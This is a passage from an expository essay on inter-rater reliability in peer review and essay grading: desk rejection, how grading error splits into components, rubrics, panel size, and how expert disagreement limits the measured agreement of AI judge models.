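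Conference data give similar values. In *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review*, Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) found a correlation between pairs of reviewers of 0.36 at ICLR 2023, a large machine learning conference, and 0.16 at CCN, a conference on computational neuroscience. A more exact subject does not guarantee agreement either. Thelwall and Holyst, who studied physics in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality*, write that experts are usually untrained in reviewing and routinely disagree substantially.

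In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS measured the consistency of its whole review procedure, including the final decisions, by giving a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the 2021 committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would change if the conference ran the process again.

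Both results describe the same data. If each committee rejected half the papers the other accepted, and they disagreed about 23% of all papers, each must have accepted about 23%. Two committees accepting that many at random would disagree about 35% of papers and have less than a quarter of their accepted papers in common. The real committees agreed clearly more than that, with a kappa of about 0.35. If each decision reflected the average opinion of three reviewers, r for a single reviewer would be about 0.3, close to the figure for journals.

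Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the 2014 experiment and attributed 50% of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. That implies an r of about 0.5, higher than most of the other estimates. With three such reviewers per committee, the two committees' lists should have shared over 60% of their papers, but the 2014 lists also shared only about half. Something between the scores and the decisions may have added noise, or the simple model of averaging three opinions may be wrong.

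### How desk rejection lowers agreement

These figures describe only the papers that reviewers read. Desk rejection removes many of the papers on which reviewers would have agreed most easily. The remaining papers are more alike, which lowers r, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

An experiment at ESA, a conference on algorithms, shows how much agreement between reviewers could be lost if the easy cases were removed. Two committees assessed the same submissions. *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, in Communications of the ACM, counts a paper as a clear reject if at least one reviewer gave it −2 and none gave it +1 or +2. One committee had 20 clear rejects and the other had 17, and neither committee considered accepting any paper that the other had clearly rejected. At least a third of all submissions were clear rejects. Clear accepts were very rare, if they existed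 at all. One paper got +2 from every reviewer on one committee, but the other committee doubted that the paper's results were meaningful.

An editor who had removed the clear rejects in advance would have left the referees with the harder cases. How much this affects their agreement depends on how well the editor can spot clear rejects. Suppose that r would be 0.44, the baccalauréat figure, if referees read every submission, and that the editor desk-rejects two thirds of them, as at Ergo. Across all submissions, consensus scores would then account for 0.44 of the total variance and referees' errors for 0.56.

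An editor who somehow knew every paper's consensus score would keep exactly the top third. The variance of consensus scores among those papers is 28% of what it was, if the scores follow a bell curve. The errors stay the same, so

r = (0.28 × 0.44) / (0.28 × 0.44 + 0.56) = 0.18

Real editors let some weak papers through and reject some good ones. If the editor's judgment is only as reliable as one referee's, the papers sent to referees remain more varied and r falls to about 0.35.

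So referees could be as reliable as the French examiners and still produce a figure close to Bornmann and colleagues' average. The difference between 0.44 and 0.34 therefore doesn't show that papers are harder to judge than school essays. This doesn't prove that referees are as reliable as the examiners, since the studies in the meta-analysis come from journals with different screening practices, and Lee and Schunn found that philosophy editors' desk-rejection rates ranged from 2% to 65%.

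A sensible guess for agreement between philosophy referees is 0.2 to 0.4 for papers that have passed an editor. Narrowing that range would require data from a philosophy journal.

### Whether disagreement is a fault

Some philosophers of science think low agreement between referees is much less worrying than it looks. Carole Lee has argued that editors often choose referees for their different expertise, and that we should not expect such referees to agree. For example, a paper might use probability theory to defend Hume's argument about miracles. A Hume scholar might recommend acceptance because the interpretation is good, while a specialist in probability recommends rejection because a proof fails. Each may be right about the part they know best. Test theory still counts their disagreement as error, because it treats referees as interchangeable.

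Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat...*, argues that critics have put too much emphasis on agreement and that peer review is effective at finding mistakes. Referees can find mistakes without agreeing. If each of two referees has an independent 40% chance of noticing a fatal error, an editor who reads both reports has a 64% chance of learning about it, compared with 40% from one report, even though the referees will differ on 48% of the papers that contain such an error.

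Both arguments seem right, but they can't explain all of the disagreement. Only 38% of the editors in Lee and Schunn's survey said they gave some consideration to choosing referees with different viewpoints, and most of those editors sometimes relied on a single review. When a journal rejects a paper after one report, it doesn't benefit from a second referee's expertise.

The NeurIPS results are even harder to explain by reviewers covering different aspects of a paper. If that were mainly why reviewers disagreed, committees that combined several reviewers should mostly have reached the same decision, but they disagreed about half of the accepted papers. Weiner's two referees don't fit the explanation well either, since a thesis can't be both trivially true and false.

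Another explanation, from Lee and Schunn, is that referees may share the same criteria but have different background beliefs about what matters in a paper, and nothing in the paper shows which beliefs are right. For example, two referees can both value originality but disagree about whether a new argument for an old conclusion is original. Some of these differences improve criticism by exposing assumptions that a uniform group would miss, but others are bias.

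Lee and Schunn's main example of bias is a 1982 study by Peters and Ceci, who resubmitted published articles to the same prestigious psychology journals that had published them, using invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90%, often citing serious methodological flaws. Lee and Schunn read this as evidence that the authors' low prestige had swayed reviewers. But these journals normally rejected 80% of submissions. If the second review were nearly independent of the first, they would have rejected most of the articles whatever names were on them. The study therefore illustrates unreliable reviewing at least as well as it illustrates prestige bias.

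Referees can agree and still judge badly. Welch points out in *Does your paper or the draw of the referee matter more?* that referees may be agreeing about a paper's true quality, but could also be agreeing about its writing style or "sexiness". Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with later citations and found no correlation among accepted papers, though they did find one among rejected papers that were later published elsewhere. Citations are a poor measure of philosophical merit, and probably an imperfect one in machine learning too, but the result suggests that reviewers were better at separating weak papers from decent ones than at ranking the good ones.

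### Referee verdicts as training labels

A developer could train a judge model on pairs of papers, one that a referee recommended and one that a referee rejected. If r is 0.34 and referees recommend one paper in five, the recommended paper has the higher consensus score in about four out of five pairs. The other pairs are labeled in the wrong order, but the data can still be useful for training if there are many pairs and the errors don't consistently favor the same kinds of paper.

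Journals' final decisions are a worse source of labels than individual referees' verdicts, because they also depend on how much a journal can publish. The Journal of Philosophy suspended new submissions in January 2026 to work through a backlog of accepted papers. Elizabeth Hannon of BJPS writes in *How to Read Rejection* of having to reject a significant portion of "a surfeit of high-quality work". Esarey simulated several review systems in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* and found that an average reader would judge most accepted papers to be below the journal's own standard. That result depends on how much the simulated readers' standards differ, but it is a good reason not to treat publication as proof of quality.

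Leaving out desk rejections removes clearly bad examples from a judge's training data, and the judge trained on Cooper and colleagues' critiques made most of its gains on bad critiques. But including desk rejections could teach the judge to penalise non-native English. BJPS notes that many of its desk rejections go to authors who are not fluent in English and have sent their paper to an entirely inappropriate journal. Once desk rejections are excluded, non-fluent authors have a better chance of publication. A writing model trained against a judge that penalised non-native English would get a higher reward for fluent prose, whatever the quality of its arguments.

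Developers would do better to keep each referee's verdict separate, with the report that explains it. If one referee finds a broken proof that the other missed, averaging "accept" and "reject" into a middling score discards the most useful fact about the paper. The reports also show whether a referee objected to the argument, the topic or the fit with the journal.

Asking referees how much disagreement they expect would also help. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell includes this in a list of questions for referees published in Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (2023). He suggests that referees say how cogent the central arguments are and, separately, whether most other experts would share their verdict or whether there is significant room for reasonable disagreement. A developer could then give less weight to a rejection if the referee expected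 other experts to disagree with it.

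## Where the disagreement comes from and what reduces it

Suppose one teacher gives a philosophy essay 8 out of 20 and another gives it 13. The teacher who gave the 8 may be strict with everyone. The two may want different things from an essay, in which case they would agree about one that had both. Or one of them may have read it late at night and would mark it differently in the morning.

Test theory splits the error in a grade along these lines, into severity, grader-by-essay difference (disagreement about particular essays that remains once severity is out of the way) and occasion error (the change in one grader's verdict on the same essay from one reading to another). Their variances add up:

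variance of grades = consensus scores + severity + grader-by-essay difference + occasion error

Single-grader reliability, r, is the variance of the consensus scores divided by this total. A remedy for one component of the total may not reduce another. For example, adding two marks to every score from a strict grader can correct for strictness, but not for careless reading.

### A decomposition of 198 marks

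Suchaut published every mark from his experiment with economics and social science scripts, so the data can be used for a worked example. In one French school district, 34 teachers marked the same three scripts, and in another, 32 teachers marked three other scripts. For each district he reports three "mean squares". The first measures how far apart the scripts' average marks are, the second measures how far apart the teachers' average marks are, and the third measures the variation that neither set of averages explains.

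The scripts' averages still contain some of the teachers' noise, so the remainder has to come off before dividing by the number of teachers. For District 1:

variance of consensus scores = (189.9 − 7.4) / 34 = 5.4

The same calculation for severity divides by the number of scripts and gives (5.0 − 7.4) / 3 = −0.8. A variance can't be negative, so the sensible estimate is zero.

| | District 1 | District 2 |
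|---|---|---|
| Mean square, scripts | 189.9 | 218.3 |
| Mean square, teachers | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Mean square, remainder | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Variance of consensus scores | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Variance of severity | 0 | 0.8 |
| Remaining variance | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Single-grader reliability, r | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Differences in severity between teachers explain none of the variance in District 1 and about 7% in District 2. Suchaut reports the small District 2 effect as not significant, although by the usual tables it is just significant at the 5% level. The teachers disagreed more about which script was good than about how strictly to mark. One teacher in District 1 gave 14 to script 2 and 9 to script 3, while a colleague gave them 5 and 17.

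The 0.42 is close to the 0.44 estimated for philosophy in the 1930s mostly by coincidence, because Suchaut chose the scripts to differ. In each district he took three scripts, which had earned 15, 11 and 9 in the real exam. The teachers' average marks for the two weaker scripts differ by only 0.2 in District 1 and 0.8 in District 2. Their reliability on those two scripts alone would be about zero in District 1 and 0.06 in District 2. Even if he had drawn the scripts at random, three per district would give only a very rough estimate of the variance between scripts.

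The design also cannot separate grader-by-essay differences from occasion error in the remaining variance, because each teacher marked each script only once.

The teachers' written comments suggest that the disagreement came from both oversights and differing standards. One teacher gave script 5 a 16 and praised the candidate's ability to analyse the documents supplied with the question. Another gave it a 9 and wrote that the candidate had misread the figures. The candidate either misread them or didn't, so one of the teachers had probably missed something. But the teacher who gave the 9 also wanted a deeper treatment of the problem and a better-connected plan, and a second reading would be less likely to change that.

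### The same grader on another day

To separate the two components, the same graders have to mark the same essays twice. Once differences in severity are removed, the correlation between two graders reflects only the consensus scores, while the correlation between one grader's two sets of marks also reflects that grader's stable view of each essay. Subtracting the first correlation from the second therefore gives the share of the remaining variation due to grader-by-essay difference, and subtracting the second from 1 gives the share due to occasion error.

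In the best-known test, published in 1935 and recounted by Leclercq and colleagues, Hartog and Rhodes had 14 historians mark 15 history scripts, erased every trace of the marking, and gave the same scripts back 12 to 19 months later. The historians changed their verdict in 92 of 210 cases, or 44%.

Two details in United Press Association's *Chance of Pass*, a newspaper report from the time, make this result less damning than it sounds. First, the examiners chose among three verdicts (fail, pass and credit), which allows more changes than a simple pass or fail. If the three were equally common, examiners choosing at random would have changed 140 verdicts, so 92 changes correspond to a kappa of about 0.34. Second, all 15 scripts had originally received the same moderate mark. Hartog and Rhodes had in effect selected scripts that were hard to tell apart, and a slight shift in an examiner's standards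 over a year could have moved several of them across a boundary. The result shows that occasion error can be large for middling scripts, but it would probably be smaller for a full range of scripts.

*Measuring Essay Assessment* (Kayapınar, 2014) used a wider range of essays and a shorter gap between gradings. Ten experienced teachers of English as a foreign language graded 44 student essays on whether university students should be free to choose their own courses, then graded them again ten weeks later, both times by general impression. On average, a teacher's two sets of marks correlated at 0.53, which would make occasion error nearly half the variance in a typical grader's marks. But the correlation was 0.88 for one teacher and 0.04 for another. The paper's tables contain slips (one grader's 44 essays add up to 70), so the exact values may be unreliable.

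Some occasion error comes from the other scripts in the batch and the order in which they are graded. Leclercq and colleagues describe an experiment by Gjorgjevski, who took scripts that graders had rated 3 on a five-point scale and put three of them in a batch of twelve better ones. Their average fell to 2.4. The average for three similar scripts in a batch of weaker ones rose to 3.87. In a related experiment, Bonniol gave the same scripts to two groups of nine graders in opposite orders, and concluded that the order explained the differences between the groups better than the graders' stated criteria did.

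An exam board or a developer collecting labels can reduce the effect of reading order with almost no extra work by shuffling the essays separately for each grader. If all graders read the essays in the same order, a mediocre essay that follows a brilliant one loses marks from every grader, so they all share an error that could have been random.

Researchers seldom measure occasion error directly, despite its importance. *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters* (Cohen, 2017) cites a collection of 75 studies, only seven of which reported how consistent graders were with themselves. Regrading is expensive, and a grader who remembers an essay isn't really judging it afresh.

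Cohen proposes a way around the expense, using only the correlations between different graders. For three graders, the reliability of grader 1 is

reliability of grader 1 = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃

A noisy grader correlates poorly with everyone, so comparing the correlations among three graders shows which of them is noisy. In data from an Israeli university entrance test, one grader correlated with two others at 0.66 and 0.65, and those two correlated with each other at 0.67. The first grader's estimated reliability is therefore 0.66 × 0.65 / 0.67 = 0.64.

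This works well for finding weak graders. But the formula assumes that all the graders have the same conception of a good essay, and Cohen's analysis of the correlations suggests that they did not. A grader with firm but unusual standards would get a low score from the formula even if she gave each essay the same mark every time she read it. So the method measures how closely a grader's marks agree with the others', and it can't replace rereading as a test of occasion error.

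### Readers who look for different things

To learn why people who judge college applicants' writing disagree, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had many readers grade the same papers. They found that more than half the variability in grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences. They then used factor analysis to group readers whose grades rose and fell together, and the results indicated that the groups valued different things in an essay.

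Disagreement is easier to reduce if readers fall into groups than if each is idiosyncratic, because a few explicit decisions about what should count might remove a lot of it. But factor analysis can also find groups in noise. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had earlier analysed 20 readers' grades of 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement and three weak "schools of thought", which they conceded might be chance groupings. They were right to concede this, because with 38 essays a correlation between two readers can easily be off by 0.15 or more, and 20 readers produce 190 such correlations, among which patterns can appear by chance.

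Cohen's data are a larger test, with 13 well-trained graders and 250 essays. Correlations between pairs of graders ranged from 0.33 to 0.72 and averaged 0.54. After correcting for noise, he found one cluster of four graders, another of eight, and one grader who fitted neither and had either used different criteria or not done the task properly. Even within the clusters, graders differed a good deal. This is decent evidence that some of the grader-by-essay difference comes from tastes that groups of graders share, but much of it seems to be personal.

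None of these readers were grading philosophy. Philosophers might divide into similar groups when they grade, given the Olympiad jurors' dispute about what counts as philosophical understanding. Nobody seems to have run a factor analysis on philosophers' grades to check.

### Correcting for severity

Severity is the easiest component to remove. If a grader's average is two marks below everyone else's, an exam board can add two marks to all of that grader's scripts.

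The gain from removing differences in severity depends on how much the graders differed. In Suchaut's experiment, it would raise r from 0.62 to 0.67 in District 2 and leave it unchanged in District 1. In Cohen's data, the graders' averages ranged from 5.80 to 7.54 on a scale from 2 to 12, and severity again accounted for about 7% of the variance. *Validity and Reliability of Scaffolded Peer Assessment of Writing From Instructor and Student Perspectives* (Cho, Schunn and Wilson, 2006) cites a study of undergraduate peer grading by Marcoulides and Simkin that estimated this share at zero.

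Kayapınar's teachers differed far more in severity. The analysis of variance implies that severity accounted for 15% to 25% of the variance in the first five rounds of grading and about 40% in the sixth, but another table in the same paper gives a figure of around two thirds. These figures can't all be right, but severity was clearly a serious problem in that group, so it isn't safe to assume it is always negligible.

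Rescaling can also do harm. A grader's average may be low because the grader is strict or because the scripts were weak, and with few scripts it is hard to tell which. With the District 2 variances, factors unrelated to severity give a grader's average over n randomly assigned scripts a variance of about 10/n, whereas severity has a variance of 0.8. Subtracting the average therefore helps only if the grader has marked more than about 13 scripts. With three scripts each, it would add roughly four times as much error as it removed. If a dataset has many experts who each contribute a handful of grades, the correction should move each grader's average only part of the way towards the common average.

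Graders also differ in how much of the scale they use. The standard deviation of marks was 2.40 for one of Cohen's graders and only 1.29 for another. Cohen warns that correcting for this by stretching the narrower marks until the spreads match can magnify error. Some of the spread in anyone's marks is noise, and stretching enlarges that too.

Philosophy examiners in France use a softer version of rescaling. Burbage (2018), in *Eléments d’évaluation des copies du baccalauréat et d’harmonisation des notations*, a working document from the philosophy inspectorate, tells examiners to keep their median mark near 11.5 out of 20, in consultation with colleagues. An examiner whose median is 9 will notice and adjust. This disadvantages candidates whose scripts are in an unusually strong batch. Suchaut objects that this kind of harmonisation changes only the overall scale and doesn't reduce disagreements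 over particular scripts. If his 66 teachers were typical, those disagreements are most of the problem.

### Comparing essays in pairs

Another way to remove the effect of differences in severity is to ask graders which of two essays is better. A strict grader and a lenient one can both answer that without agreeing on what deserves a 12. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, and Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking reliability lists it among the alternatives to marking.

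With enough comparisons, a statistical model can place all the essays on one scale. But a grader who prizes originality will still prefer the original essay, so comparison doesn't reduce grader-by-essay differences. In District 2, pairwise comparison could at most produce the same increase from 0.62 to 0.67 by cancelling severity. It may also help if people find comparing easier than scoring, but that needs separate evidence.

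Adaptive comparative judgment is meant to save work by choosing each new pair based on earlier results, usually matching essays that have done about equally well. Its advocates have reported very high reliabilities, but critics reply that the adaptive pairing inflates them.

For example, judges might compare four equally good essays by tossing a coin, with A beating B and C beating D. An adaptive scheme then matches the two winners, A and C, and the two losers, B and D. Every possible set of results fits a ranking with no contradictions. If A and B win, for instance, A comes first, B and C are in the middle, and D is last. If the winners had instead met the losers, with A against D and B against C, there would have been a one in four chance of a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Such a circle is evidence that the judges can't tell the essays apart, but the adaptive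 scheme never makes the comparisons that could produce it.

Longer contests produce contradictions, but adaptive pairing still leaves out the matches that would best expose a false ranking, those between essays far apart in the ranking. A reliability coefficient calculated from the fitted scale then counts some of the luck as real differences in quality. The critics' argument seems sound, although the size of the inflation must depend on how many comparisons each essay gets and how early the adaptive pairing starts. The cleanest check is to have two separate groups of judges rank the same essays and then correlate the rankings.

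In comparative judgment, each essay's position combines many decisions by several people. Even an accurate coefficient of 0.9 would therefore be comparable to the reliability of a panel's average, not to r, and would not mean that individual judges agreed at 0.9.

### Reading again or finding someone else

Having a grader reread an essay reduces occasion error but leaves the grader's own tastes in place, so its usefulness depends on how large each is. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, cite a review that put graders' consistency with themselves at about 0.70 when they used a rubric. No comparable figure seems to exist for philosophy. If philosophy graders' consistency with themselves were also 0.70, and r were 0.44, then 44% of the variance would come from consensus scores, 26% from the grader's own tastes and 30% from occasion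 error.

A second reading by the same grader halves the occasion error, and the reliability of the average becomes

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.26 + 0.15) = 0.52

A reading by a second grader halves both kinds of error and gives a reliability of 0.61. This is nearly as high as the limit if the first grader reread the essay endlessly, which is 0.44/0.70, or 0.63.

Rereading is still useful because it is the only way to find the grader whose self-correlation is 0.04, and it costs less than recruiting another expert. It might also help with mistakes such as overlooking a premise, provided the grader doesn't remember the old verdict and repeat it.

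### Rubrics, training and meetings

When graders disagree because they use different criteria, they need to agree on what to reward. A rubric lists the criteria, graders learn to apply them in training, and in moderation meetings they compare their marks and settle on a common standard.

In Kayapınar's study, rubrics seemed to make grading more consistent. Teachers graded the same 44 essays twice by general impression, then twice with a checklist, then twice with a detailed scale. Their average self-correlation rose from 0.53 for general impression to 0.72 with the checklist and 0.67 with the scale. The generalizability coefficient, which is related to the ICC, rose from 0.26 for general impression to 0.57 for the scale. But everyone used the tools in the same order, ten weeks apart. The teachers had already graded the essays four times before using the scale, and practice alone might have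 made them more consistent.

Rezaei and Lovorn found the opposite of what they expected. They wrote two essays on economic globalization, an eloquent one that didn't answer the question and one that answered every part of it but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. More than 300 students, many of them working teachers, graded one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one that gave 10 points to mechanics and 90 to organisation, understanding and sources.

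The rubric made the marks more scattered. In three of the four groups the standard deviation rose from about 10 to about 15, and in the fourth it rose from 12.6 to 14.9. The graders also ignored much of the rubric. The eloquent essay cited no sources, yet graders gave it an average of 8.65 out of 15 for citations, and at least one gave it 22 out of 15. It also scored higher than the other essay on the criteria for understanding the subject.

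The wider scatter is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks. We can't calculate r because each grader marked only one essay. Among the education students, the gap between the two essays grew from 6.8 to 9.5 points with the rubric, almost in proportion to the scatter. The rubric seems to have spread their marks out without making them noisier relative to the differences between essays. It did worse among the business students, where it cut the lead of the essay that answered the question from 5 points to less than 1.

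Hardly any of these graders had been trained to use the rubric, and Rezaei and Lovorn suggest that this explains much of their disagreement. But trained graders also disagree. Agreement among Cohen's averaged 0.54, and Brimi's English teachers still gave widely different marks after two days of training. Neither study compared trained and untrained graders on the same essays, so neither measured the effect of training. Rezaei and Lovorn also cite research suggesting that this effect may fade soon after the session.

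Large exam boards monitor graders throughout marking instead of relying on a single session. *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?* describes how they insert "seed" scripts, already marked by senior examiners, at random intervals in each grader's allocation. The graders can't tell which scripts these are, and the board watches for anyone whose marks drift from the agreed ones. This catches growing severity and carelessness early. It also trains graders to match the senior examiners, so its value depends on how good the senior examiners' judgment is.

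English school exams give an idea of how much disagreement can remain in a professional marking system. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that a senior examiner would have given the same grade as the original marker in 96% of cases in mathematics, about 74% in economics and about 56% in history. A history script near a boundary can change grade over a mark or two that either examiner could defend, so HEPI's description of the other grades as wrong is too strong for history. The order of the subjects resembles that in the French results, with the least agreement in the essay subject.

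Moderation meetings can reduce disagreement more than written criteria because graders discuss actual essays. After long meetings, Cooper and colleagues' graders still disagreed widely on only three of 52 critiques. One grader can point out a flaw that the others missed. If a critique rests on a misreading of the position it attacks, for example, everyone should lower their grade once someone notices.

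But people also give way to confident or senior colleagues, and the resulting marks look the same. If four philosophy graders with an r of 0.44 mark independently, their average has a reliability of 0.76. If they meet first and all adopt the most forceful member's mark, they agree perfectly, but the reliability of that mark as an estimate of the consensus score is still 0.44. Graders should therefore record independent marks before they talk, and researchers should calculate r from those marks.

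### Agreement by omission

Graders also agree more when they are asked only about things that are easy to judge. Rezaei and Lovorn cite the critic Alfie Kohn's observation that graders agree more easily about spelling and organization than about other qualities. A rubric that gives more weight to those features will usually raise r, even if nobody's judgment has improved.

Kayapınar's scale illustrates the temptation. Its 23 items, each scored from 0 to 4, include articles, pronouns, prepositions, capitalization, indentation and whether the essay has an appropriate title. The items closest to the quality of the argument concern supporting sentences, development and unity. None of the items assesses whether the reasons given are good, although the students were arguing for a position. That omission may be reasonable in a test of English as a foreign language, but in philosophy the quality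 of the reasons is the main thing to grade.

A simple model shows what such an omission costs. Suppose that the quality of a philosophy essay is the sum of two unrelated parts, structure and insight, and that each varies equally between essays. Graders agree at 0.80 about structure but only at 0.25 about insight, and their errors are independent. If each part has a variance of 1, the error variances are 0.25 and 3. For a grade that covers both parts,

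r = 2 / (2 + 0.25 + 3) = 0.38

A rubric that covers structure alone more than doubles this, to 0.80.

For a single grader, the narrow rubric, which covers only structure, is no worse than the full one. Its marks correlate with true quality at 0.63, compared with 0.62 for the full grade, because insight is so hard to grade that one person's opinion of it adds about as much noise as information. With ten graders, averaging removes most of the noise about insight, and the full grade's correlation with quality rises to 0.93. The structure-only grade reaches 0.70 and can never exceed 0.71, however many people apply it. An organisation that can get only one reading per essay might defend the narrow rubric, but one that combines many readings would lose most of the benefit of averaging by using it.

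Burbage's guidance for French philosophy examiners forbids a points scheme and asks for one overall judgment, but it sets minimum or maximum marks for recognisable kinds of script. An essay that merely recites accurate but irrelevant course material should get no more than 10. An essay with a constructed line of reasoning and justified claims should get at least 12, and one that also explains the problem behind the question and uses relevant references should get at least 16.

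These rules don't tell examiners to count anything, but they limit how far two examiners can diverge. Examiners must still use philosophical judgment to decide whether a reference is relevant or a claim justified. One rule gives at least 8 to any essay that contains a few philosophical references, even if they have nothing to do with the question. This makes agreement easy, since any two examiners can agree that an essay mentions Kant. As a minimum for struggling beginners, the rule is kind and fairly harmless, but it rewards the name-dropping that the Olympiad jurors all reject as a sign of understanding.

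### How many graders

Some disagreement will remain after severity corrections, clearer criteria and careful reading, and the only general way to reduce it is to average marks from more graders. The table applies the Spearman-Brown formula to the estimate of 0.44 for philosophy and to the plausible alternatives of 0.35 and 0.55. The last column shows the typical distance, in marks out of 20, between a panel's average and the consensus score, assuming that r is 0.44 and that individual marks have a standard deviation of 3, as they did across Suchaut's scripts.

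| Graders | If r = 0.35 | If r = 0.44 | If r = 0.55 | Typical error in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.6 |

The first few extra graders reduce error the most. Going from one grader to three removes almost a mark of error with two extra readings, while going from five to twelve removes less than half a mark with seven. Three to five graders seem sensible for most purposes. Developers could justify twelve for a small test set meant for comparing judge models, because they would reuse the same grades many times.

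Panels can make up for limited expertise to some extent. Cho and colleagues studied 708 students who graded each other's papers in 16 university courses, with detailed rubrics and incentives to take the grading seriously. They concluded that the average grade from at least four students was highly reliable and as valid as an instructor's grade. They measured validity by agreement with instructors, which they could check in only five of the courses, mostly in psychology. It is much less certain that four undergraduates could match a philosopher in judging a subtle argument, since they might all miss the same flaw.

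They also found that the students had little reason to trust the grades, because each student saw only a handful of conflicting marks on one paper. The instructor could see how well the averages ranked the whole class. An average can be reliable even when the individual marks vary widely, so a philosopher who has received two contradictory referee reports may be too pessimistic about the reliability of a larger panel's combined judgment.

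The formula treats the graders as a random sample from a larger population, but they rarely are. Five colleagues from a department that prizes historical scholarship will converge on that department's view of an essay, which may differ from the view in a department that prizes formal argument. The same problem arises when graders favour conclusions they agree with. In such cases, recruiting graders with different training can help more than recruiting more of the same kind.

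## The limit that disagreement sets on measured agreement with experts

Developers usually test a judge model on texts that experts have graded, and report how closely its scores match theirs. Some of the mismatch comes from the experts' own errors, so even a flawless judge would fall short of perfect agreement, and far short if the experts were as unreliable as the French philosophy examiners.

### The ceiling for scores

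If a judge's scores are unrelated to an expert's errors, they can rise and fall with the expert's grades only through the consensus scores. But the errors also widen the spread of the expert's grades, and a correlation divides by that spread. Since r is the consensus scores' share of the variance, their standard deviation is √r times that of the grades, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor:

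correlation with one expert = correlation with the consensus score × √r

This is the attenuation formula. When the correlation between two experts' scores, r, is 0.44, a judge that reproduced the consensus score exactly would correlate with any one expert at only √r, or 0.66. The correlation between two experts is lower than this because both experts make errors.

The correlation between two experts, 0.44, is well below the ceiling for a judge's correlation with an expert, which is 0.66. A judge that correlates with an expert at 0.44 has a correlation of 0.44/0.66, or 0.66, with the consensus score, the same as a single expert. A judge that reaches 0.55 has a consensus correlation of 0.83, about as good as the average of three experts. A judge that reaches 0.66 correlates perfectly with the consensus, although all three results look mediocre.

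A judge's agreement with humans is hard to interpret without knowing how much the humans agree with one another. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues, 2026), students wrote replies to AI-generated arguments for theses such as the claim that humans are born with an innate capacity for language. Two fellow students, a teacher and six models assessed each of the 35 replies. For all but one model, agreement with the human assessments was 0.33 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure for ordered ratings. Adewumi and colleagues conclude that the models generally align with the humans. That conclusion would be fair if the three human assessors agreed with one another at about 0.33, but not if they agreed at 0.7.

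### The ceiling for choices

Suppose experts pick the better of two texts, and each independently sides with the majority with probability p. Two experts agree if both side with the majority or both go against it, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². A perfect judge, which always picks the majority's favourite, agrees with an expert with probability p. If p is 0.8, two experts agree 68% of the time, and the perfect judge agrees with an expert 80% of the time.

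To find the ceiling from the rate A at which two experts agree, we can turn the formula around:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

This assumes that every pair of texts is equally hard, which is unlikely. At the other extreme, all experts might agree on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the remaining 64%. Two experts would again agree 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%). But a perfect judge would also agree with an expert only 68% of the time, because it would match the random choices only half the time. An agreement rate of 68% between experts is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 68% to 80%.

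It takes at least four votes on each pair to tell whether all pairs are equally hard or whether some are clear and experts choose at random on the rest. Three votes aren't enough, because the share of unanimous pairs among three experts follows directly from the agreement rate between two. Four experts would split evenly on 15% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on 24% if the pairs were a mixture.

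The best-known recent figures of this kind come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts from each occupation compared pieces of work without labels showing which person or model had produced them, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, while an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7%. The paper describes the grader as only 5% below the experts.

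The gap between the grader and the experts is larger than it first appears. If all pairs were equally hard, an expert would side with the majority 82% of the time and the grader about 74% of the time. The agreement formula also gives half credit when only one side calls a tie, so a grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's agreement above 50% is about three quarters of the experts'. These conversions are rough because they ignore ties, and the maximum score for a perfect grader could be anywhere from about 71% to 82%.

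The overall figure of 65.7% overstates how well the automated grader would do on the strongest work. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. The grader did worse on work from strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own responses.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a similar agreement rate in legal philosophy. On its test, built from opinions in US Supreme Court cases, pairs of law-trained annotators agreed about 68% to 70% of the time. With two equally common labels, a rate of 69% would imply a ceiling of at most 81% on measured agreement. With more labels, the same rate would reflect stronger agreement, because fewer matches would occur by chance.

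### Essays that could not test a judge

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, report an extreme case of low agreement from an undergraduate physics programme, although many of the essays were closer to the philosophy and history of science. They used 60 scripts, some written by students and others by AI, each containing five essays of about 300 words. Topics included the debate between Kuhn and Popper, interpretations of quantum mechanics and how scientists came to understand electricity. Five experienced markers graded the scripts out of 100 without knowing who wrote them.

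The markers' intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.035, and the average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054. Two markers differed by an average of 6.84 marks on a script. If they had drawn marks at random from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the actual marks (6.1), they would have differed by about 6.9, so their agreement on individual scripts was barely better than chance.

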